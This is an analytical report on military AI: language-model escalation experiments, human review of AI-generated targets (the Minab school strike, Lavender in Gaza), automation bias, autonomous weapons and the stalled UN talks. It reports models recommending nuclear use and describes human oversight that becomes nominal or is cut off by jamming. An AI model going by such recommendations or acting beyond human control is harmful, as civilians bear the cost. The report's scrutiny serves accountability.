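Sensitivity to wording is a weaker reason to dismiss these experiments, because real decision support has the same problem. A staff officer who asks a language model for advice must also describe the crisis, state an objective, say how much time is left and choose a language to write in. In a real emergency, that description would probably be alarming. Two officers who worded the same facts differently could get opposite recommendations without knowing it, and allied headquarters could disagree because they used the model in different languages.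 According to the King's College article, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT," and Payne's concern is with this kind of advisory use.

### Advisers, opponents and stand-ins

The case for using such models as *advisers* is stronger when staff want a range of options and arguments than when they want a single recommendation. Staff who ask once see only one of the answers the model might give. To see how much the answers vary, they would need to repeat the question, reorder the options, and try it with and without the deadline. If the answer switches between a conventional response and a nuclear threat, staff should tell the commander about the switch, not just the most common answer. Even a consistent model may give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in Jensen and colleagues' escalation tests, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. None of these experiments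 measured whether people who receive such advice make different decisions.

An aggressive and deceptive simulated opponent can still give officers good practice. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game with NATO defence attachés in November 2025, in which an AI adversary followed a model of a state's objectives, institutions and escalation thresholds. Designers who set these thresholds partly decide in advance when the opponent will escalate, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how the real country would act. Officers who only face an opponent that makes no concessions may also stop offering a way out that a real enemy might take.

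Using the models as *stand-ins for human leaders* has the least support. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce data about models, while people still make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis. League and Dawson note that repeating the games does not remove a model's bias. Checking the models against real leaders is especially hard here because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

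League and Dawson still think AI players deserve study in their own right, because they expect future decisions to come from people and AI working together. In that case, researchers would need to test the whole team, including whether its human members notice a bad recommendation and have time to reject it.

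## Human approval: what reviewers can check at high speed

A reviewer's ability to catch a bad recommendation depends on what they can check and how long they have. An officer who approves a target has to answer several questions, and the targeting software may not show everything needed to answer them.

### Four questions behind one approval

The reviewer needs to know whether the system has identified the object correctly, whether the information is current, whether an attack would be lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. Under the law of war, forces may attack only military objectives, which are roughly things that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with that advantage.

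| Question | What the reviewer needs | What the screen may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object what the system says? | The original image or intercept | Poor viewing conditions, objects the software often confuses |
| Is the information current? | The date someone last confirmed what the site is for | That date, if a new entry repeats an old report |
| Is the target lawful? | The site's present use, or who the people are | Another agency's notes, schools missing from the list of protected sites |
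| Is the civilian harm acceptable? | Who will be there at that hour, what the weapon will do, what the attack would gain | Daily routines, such as when lessons start |

A system can identify an object correctly without settling whether attacking it is lawful. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven's vision software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the three men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

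One bad entry can also make three of the four checks give the wrong answer. If it leads a reviewer to believe that a school is a naval building, attacking the school will look lawful, and the estimate of civilian deaths will leave out the children.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that if human reviewers redo the system's work, the force loses most of the speed it gained, and if they don't, there is little point in having them. In practice, they can catch obvious errors but can't verify the reasoning. This is a fair description of a reviewer facing hundreds of intercepts, but checking can be much quicker than doing the original work. For example, a reviewer can see in a few seconds that the newest photograph in a file is ten years old, if the interface shows the date.

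### How many reviewers do 1,000 targets need?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so each review could have lasted longer than that. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 people working 12 hours each.

| Review per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | People on 12-hour shifts | People for 400 targets |
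|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 | 17 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 | 67 |

The US air operations centre for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had nearly 2,000 staff, so a large headquarters could easily find 42 reviewers. A cell of 20 people, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, could spend only about 14 minutes on each target, even if it did nothing else.

The first day's targets in Iran came largely from CENTCOM's existing list, so the review may also have happened long before the strike. At five targets a day, staff could have reviewed 1,000 in 200 working days, with plenty of time for each. But those reviews could have been out of date by the time of the strike. Rechecking all 1,000 just before the war, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for seven people.

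The pace of strikes therefore can't show whether reviewers were careful. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he gave no measurements. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. That finding is more specific, but it concerns compiling lists rather than reviewing them. Maven's unreleased records could show how carefully reviewers worked if they include when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they decided.

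### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The best-known experiments used students, pilots and members of the public, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is among targeting staff.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports the experiment closest to targeting. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to attack. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, which made their decisions substantially worse. However, the images were hard to judge and nobody faced real consequences.

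In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. That is a reason to tell officers that someone will examine their approvals afterwards.

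A very unreliable machine may cause less automation bias, because people learn to distrust it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models have probably improved. If a later version were right 99% of the time, an officer who reviews 24 targets per shift would see a wrong one about once every four shifts, and would find it hard to stay alert for it. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewers would still have ten wrong ones to catch.

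People also make the opposite mistake and act against correct data from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they thought it was descending to attack. The ship's own system correctly showed the airliner climbing.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total at 157 to 168. These figures appear in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the most detailed public account of the attack.

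The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carries a Washington Post analysis of satellite images that found separate entrances added by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

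US targeting data still classified the building as military. Just Security, a law and policy website, traces the error to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had recognised the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but the people who developed the targets did not know this. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst's note did not reach them partly because the computer systems were not connected.

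Press reports also describe warnings as ignored. If this note is one of those warnings, "unseen" would be a better word. Training officers to take warnings seriously would not help prevent another such strike if the warnings never reached them.

Another safeguard had weakened. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site.

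### What AI contributed

In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By October, people involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

The two accounts are compatible. Software that ranks targets from a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval facility. People working from the same database could make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners put the wrong building on the target list, and the databases used to check for such errors still had the embassy's old address.

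AI may still have made the mistake more likely to go through. When a list takes minutes to compile, people have fewer chances to ask when an analyst last looked at the building. Reviewers may also have taken a recommendation from Maven as fresh confirmation when it only repeated the old entry. The public evidence for this comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and it doesn't show who reviewed the school, for how long or what they saw. It is also unclear whether this was the automation bias found in the experiments, because the students had instruments that contradicted the aid, while the reviewers may have had nothing that contradicted Maven.

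Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This may well be true if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned, but it leaves open whether a targeting system should warn users that an entry is years old. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that AI can compare old and new satellite images for changes, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is plausible, but that person may not have had the information to decide well.

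The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its investigation. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. In May the head of CENTCOM said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July lawmakers called on the Pentagon to publish the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

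By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. President Trump has said that he doesn't think the United States hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that it did, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

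### Somalia: did AI raise the number of deaths?

A single strike can show how a mistake happens but not whether AI makes mistakes more common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to answer that question using the history of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's vision software arrived in December 2017. It reports that civilian deaths increased after that date and finds no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has already made US strikes safer, since safer strikes would be expected to kill fewer civilians.

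It is much weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to attack and relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would die. By the US military's counts, strikes rose from about 15 in 2016 to 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Most of the 2017 increase came before Maven arrived. More strikes under looser rules could easily have killed more civilians without any AI.

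Looser rules could therefore explain the rise, although this doesn't prove they did. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017, when commanders had the looser rules but not Maven, with 2018, when they had both. It would also count civilian deaths per strike, since the number of strikes was growing. Even this comparison would rest on a few dozen strikes, and one attack on a crowded house could reverse the result.

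The larger obstacle is that the US military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted. Operators in Somalia disconnected it for a time, so some strikes after December 2017 probably involved no AI. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. Lessons from Somalia may not apply to a campaign with closer supervision.

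### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most specific claims about review times come from Gaza, where Israel has used two AI systems to propose targets. Habsora, or the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972* and its partner Local Call that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

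One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts, while spending 30 minutes on each would take 18,500 hours. The officers also said the army had approved the system's use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Checking that the target is male would catch very few of those mistakes. A reviewer would notice if the system had picked a militant's wife, who might be using his phone, but not if the phone now belonged to his brother or if a different man had the same name. A longer look at the same screen might not reveal these errors either, so what reviewers check matters as well as how long they spend.

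The Israeli army disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they said people did under pressure. The army did not publish review times that would contradict the 20-second figure. However, the officers were anonymous, and their experience may not represent every unit or phase of the war.

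Less is publicly known about how people reviewed the Gospel's proposals. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said before the war that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. A staff that had a week for each target would have had to grow many times over to review them as thoroughly. The army said its goal was a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the system is accurate or that analysts have stopped questioning it.

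### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

The argument that AI could protect civilians is strong in principle, and Minab supports it. Software could have compared the satellite images from before and after the conversion, looked for the school in public records and found the analyst's note. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who said AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The same kind of link could carry a late warning to a crew that the building they are about to attack is a school.

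AI could also free up time for review. In a hypothetical example, ten analysts each work 12 hours, spend 45 minutes preparing each target and 15 minutes reviewing it, and finish 120 targets. New software then cuts preparation to five minutes.

| Invented case | Preparation | Review | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 45 min | 15 min | 120 |
| All the saving goes to more targets | 5 min | 15 min | 360 |
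| All the saving goes to review | 5 min | 55 min | 120 |

The commander decides whether the time saved by the software goes to more careful review or to more targets. In Iran, leaders publicly celebrated the number of targets and had cut the staff who worked on civilian harm, which suggests that most of the saved time did not go to review.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Suppliers may now see a market for these features. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) describes the company as focusing on civilian protection, but the pitch isn't evidence that fewer civilians will die.

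A small exercise could test whether flagging old information helps reviewers catch errors. Organisers would plant errors in a set of target files, such as a clinic with an old military label, and randomly give half the reviewers software that flags old information. If reviewers caught 50% of the errors without the flags and 80% with them, about 40 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Varying the time allowed for each file would show when reviewers start to miss more errors. The share of planted errors caught is a better measure than the rejection rate, because reviewers may reject few targets either when the targeting software is good or when they approve everything unread.

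The effect on real deaths is harder to measure. Researchers would need to know which strikes AI assisted, how old the information was, how long each reviewer spent, and which rules applied. They would then compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI, accounting for the weapon, the time of day and how many people lived nearby. They would also need the total number of strikes, because AI could halve deaths per strike and still lead to more deaths overall if the force carried out three times as many strikes.

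All of this depends on someone finding out after a strike who was killed. Lewis considers the lack of such checks a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because a force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

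## Weapons that select and attack targets without an operator

A reviewer can stop a bad attack only while someone can still communicate with the weapon. Heavy radio jamming may cut that contact well before the weapon arrives, so armed forces are moving the last steps of the kill chain onto the weapon. Most drones built this way still attack a target that a person picked, but some weapons pick their own, and governments have argued for more than a decade about the rules for those.

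### From finding the way to choosing the target

The word "autonomous" covers several abilities, which leave very different amounts to a person.

The most modest form of autonomy is *navigation without satellite signals*. A drone normally gets its position from a system such as GPS. If jamming blocks the signal, software can estimate the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images, but a person still chooses the destination.

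Software that can *hold a lock* flies the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a truck on the video feed, and the software keeps the truck in view and steers towards it. The pilot chooses the target but doesn't have to fly the drone after marking it, and nobody can call off the attack if the link fails.

For a weapon that *chooses among targets in an area*, a person sets the area, the time limit and the kind of target, such as tanks. The weapon then searches the area and attacks what matches, so nobody knows at launch which object it will hit.

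*Coordination* means that several weapons share information and divide the work. It can be combined with any of the other abilities. A group of drones may only determine which drone first strikes a target that a person chose, or it may also find the targets.

| Ability | What a person decides | What the weapon decides | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The destination and target | The route | No |
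| Holding a lock | The exact target | How to reach it | No |
| Choosing in an area | Area, time limit, kind of target | Which object to attack | Yes |
| Coordination | Varies | Who does what, and when | Only if the group also selects targets |

The last column uses the usual definition, which the Pentagon's policy shares, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that meet this definition because they can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

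Once a drone is in flight, it is harder to distinguish between following a target the operator chose and selecting a new one. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the truck passes behind some trees, and the drone locks onto a truck that comes out the other side. If it is a different truck, the software has in effect selected a target, although nobody designed it to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The lack of a definition also confuses public debate, because one writer may call a drone autonomous if it can stay locked on a target its operator chose, while another reserves the word for drones that search for their own targets.

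### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. The link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most, because the drone is then low, far from the pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. Software that can fly the last few hundred metres removes the need for a link during that stage.

A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed that such weapons are necessary for this reason. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar account in September 2026, saying that some small attack drones in Ukraine now use computer vision to keep flying at their targets after losing GPS or the radio link (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

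In a hypothetical attack with 100 remotely piloted drones, 60 reach the target area. The control link lasts to the end for a third of those, or 20 drones, and the pilots hit their targets with 16 of them (80%).

| Invented case | Reach the area | Link or lock holds | Hit if it holds | Hits per 100 launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control throughout | 60% | 33% | 80% | 16 |
| Software holds the lock | 60% | 90% | 80% | 43 |
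| Lock, plus navigation without satellites | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65 |

Holding the lock nearly triples the number of hits, but the total can't exceed 60 because 40 of the 100 drones don't arrive. In the table's middle row, 72% of the drones that *arrived* hit their target. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, while the unit that launched all 100 drones would count 43 hits.

None of this requires the weapon to choose a target. Jamming creates demand for weapons that do only when the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to mark, or when the targets are moving far beyond radio range. A shortage of pilots also creates demand for them, since one person can launch ten drones that search for targets themselves but can't fly ten at once.

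Controlling a drone through an optical fibre is a cheaper way to overcome jamming than making it autonomous. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits range, adds weight and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact. A force that says jamming left it no alternative to autonomy should explain why fibre would not have worked.

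### What Ukraine and Russia actually use

The most widely repeated hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that automated guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two. These rates are estimates from people close to the programme, not results from a controlled count. If they refer to all drones launched, keeping a lock on the target is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because many drones fail on the way. Units that receive new equipment first may also have the best pilots.

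The improvement also did not apply to most of the drones in use. In the same study, Bondar put Ukraine's 2024 purchases of AI-enhanced drones at about 10,000 out of nearly two million drones, or 0.5%. The number then grew quickly. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That figure is a supplier's delivery plan, and some kits will have sat in warehouses or been lost with drones that never reached a target.

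Evidence for the more advanced abilities is thinner.

| Ability | Public evidence | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | In use by both sides | Ukrainian officials, analysts of wrecked drones |
| Holding a lock | In use, on a minority of drones in 2024 and early 2025 | Field units, makers, General Caine |
| Choosing in an area | A Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets | Ukraine's military intelligence agency, June 2025 |
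| Coordination | More than 100 Ukrainian missions, usually with three drones | The Wall Street Journal, September 2025 |

The claim about the Russian V2U drone comes from Ukraine, which examined wreckage. Wreckage can show that a drone carried the equipment to select targets, but it can't easily show how often the drone selected them or how often it was right. In the coordinated Ukrainian missions, which used software from the company Swarmer, the drones coordinated their timing with one another. Soldiers set the target, however, so by most definitions the drones were not autonomous weapons.

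Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, states that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. This is probably true of a few systems, but most of the public evidence describes software that finishes an attack a person started. The most detailed evidence is more than a year old, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies change their drones within months, so the share of drones that select targets may well be higher now.

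Caine also said that a new Russian recruit may survive only 20 to 30 minutes after arriving at some parts of the front. He blamed cheap precision weapons in general, and many of those are ordinary remotely piloted drones, so the figure is poor evidence for what autonomy adds.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. A unit could fit every drone with the guidance software, switch it on for a random half of the flights, and record each launch, arrival and hit. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 flights in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ukrainian units may already have run such tests and have good reasons not to publish the results.

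### What the United States has fielded

The United States has tried to buy large numbers of such systems before. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the military had received hundreds. The programme passed to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

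Swarm Forge is another of the seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, along with Ender's Foundry and Agent Network. It pairs combat units with technology companies in a competition to find and test ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. Because it is meant to discover tactics, a better sign of success than the number of drones would be a tactic that ordinary units adopt and that still works against an opponent who has seen it before.

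The Pentagon keeps changing who is responsible for these systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership. Three months later Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

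The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. A nominee for commander is due by 7 January, and talks with Congress are due by the end of December because a new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The mission statement focuses on producing cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap weapons. Whether those weapons should select their own targets is a separate decision, because a cheap drone with a human pilot can also destroy expensive equipment.

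Some unmanned systems are already in service. In December 2025 Central Command announced a squadron of LUCAS drones, low-cost one-way attack aircraft that it described as able to operate autonomously. That description would also fit a drone that flies itself to fixed coordinates and never selects a target. In June 2026 an autonomous boat, the Corsair, picked up two Army helicopter pilots who had crashed near Oman. Harper reports that Caine credited years of practice by the naval task force that ran the boat. The rescue shows that autonomous navigation works at sea in a war zone, but it did not involve an attack.

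Uncrewed combat aircraft are at an earlier stage. The Air Force wants uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, and two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Air Force officials have said a person will authorise any use of weapons. Keeping that promise depends on the link between the crewed fighter and the uncrewed jets, which an opponent would try to jam.

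### Decoys and mistaken identity

A weapon that selects targets has to recognise them, and an opponent can interfere with that cheaply. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may look real to both ordinary and infrared cameras. Decoys fool people too, but a pilot may notice that the tank has left no tracks in the mud, and pilots don't all make the same mistake. Anything that fools one copy of the software will fool every copy until the maker retrains the model on new images from the battlefield.

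In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre tells the story of a detection system that engineers trained for several days on US Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because it had learned what walking people look like. Current models recognise far more, and a box might not fool them, but an enemy will still look for whatever the developers did not think to include in training.

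A change in surroundings can increase the share of a weapon's attacks that hit civilians, even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose the software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it would mark 45 tanks and one civilian vehicle. In an area with 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, the same software would mark four or five tanks and four civilian vehicles, so nearly half of its attacks would be on civilians. A test report that gives only the two percentages omits the number of civilian vehicles in the area that day, which is what a commander most needs to know.

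Human supervisors catch some of these errors if they have time. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They could have stopped the attack, but they had little information besides the system's classification.

### A weapon nobody can call back

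Losing the ability to recall a weapon is the hardest of these problems to solve through engineering, because the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also blocks abort orders. Designers can make a weapon abort its attack if it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it with an ordinary jammer. If the weapon continues its attack without contact, nobody can correct a mistake.

The situation may change between launch and impact. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus may be a lawful target at launch and an unlawful one on impact. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships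 and radars. A tank can be abandoned or its crew can surrender, but it does not switch to civilian use as a bus can.

Time limits help for the same reason. If the status of a target has a 1% chance of changing in any given minute, the chance that it has changed is about 2% after two minutes and 26% after thirty. The status is therefore unlikely to change while a drone holds a lock for the last twenty seconds, but a drone that circles for half an hour needs a much better way to handle changes, such as a bus emptying and filling again.

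### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued by Hicks in January 2023. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. Lawfare explains that it prohibits no particular weapon and only determines which ones need an extra review.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That may mean approving each attack, or deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination.

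A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials before development begins and again before it enters service. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. If an exempt unmanned weapon loses its link to the operator, for example through jamming, it must not go on to select new targets by itself.

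The review is less of a barrier than it sounds. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that certain officials can waive it in cases of "urgent military need", and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The military may not have been developing such weapons, or it may have fitted its projects into the exemptions. The directive is also an internal order, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A supplier that wants a firmer limit has to seek one in its contract, as Anthropic tried to do.

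A rewrite is under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, because AI systems change so quickly. That is a good reason for yearly reviews. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month. Senator Gallego worries that the revision will shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgement. Whether he is right depends on whether the new text keeps the tests and the rule about lost links.

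### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

In 2023, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without saying whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared the draft good enough to start negotiating from in September 2025, and that the number had grown to over 70 a year later.

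The draft text grew weaker in the meantime. The ICRC's working paper notes that an earlier draft had limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and that this limit was gone by August 2026. The ICRC still supported the draft, and listed as essential the requirement that weapons select and attack targets predictably and reliably. That requirement was also dropped in the last session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including human review of targets that AI selects. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, describes about 15 hours of amendments behind closed doors. The US and Russian delegations each had around ten lawyers, nearly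 twice as many as the others, and small delegations could not keep up.

The experts adopted the text by consensus on 4 September, as their chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript). "Consensus without agreement", posed as a question in the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), seems a fair description of a text whose supporters wanted such different things from it.

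The review conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the decision changed. Løvold favours a treaty, and his judgements reflect that, but the sequence of drafts is informative. Early in the week, most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

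Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Either Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law. No CCW rule specific to autonomous weapons binds any state today.

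### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law

Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Their starting point is reasonable, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, whatever technology is involved. A new treaty might also set definitions that engineers will soon make obsolete, or forbid a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than a pilot would.

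The majority at the review conference answered that states wrote those laws for decisions that people make. Existing law forbids a commander to launch an attack whose civilian harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify how long or over how large an area a weapon may search before the commander can no longer judge that harm. Two armies could both claim to obey the law while one lets its drones search for targets for two minutes and the other for two days, a difference that a written limit would at least make visible.

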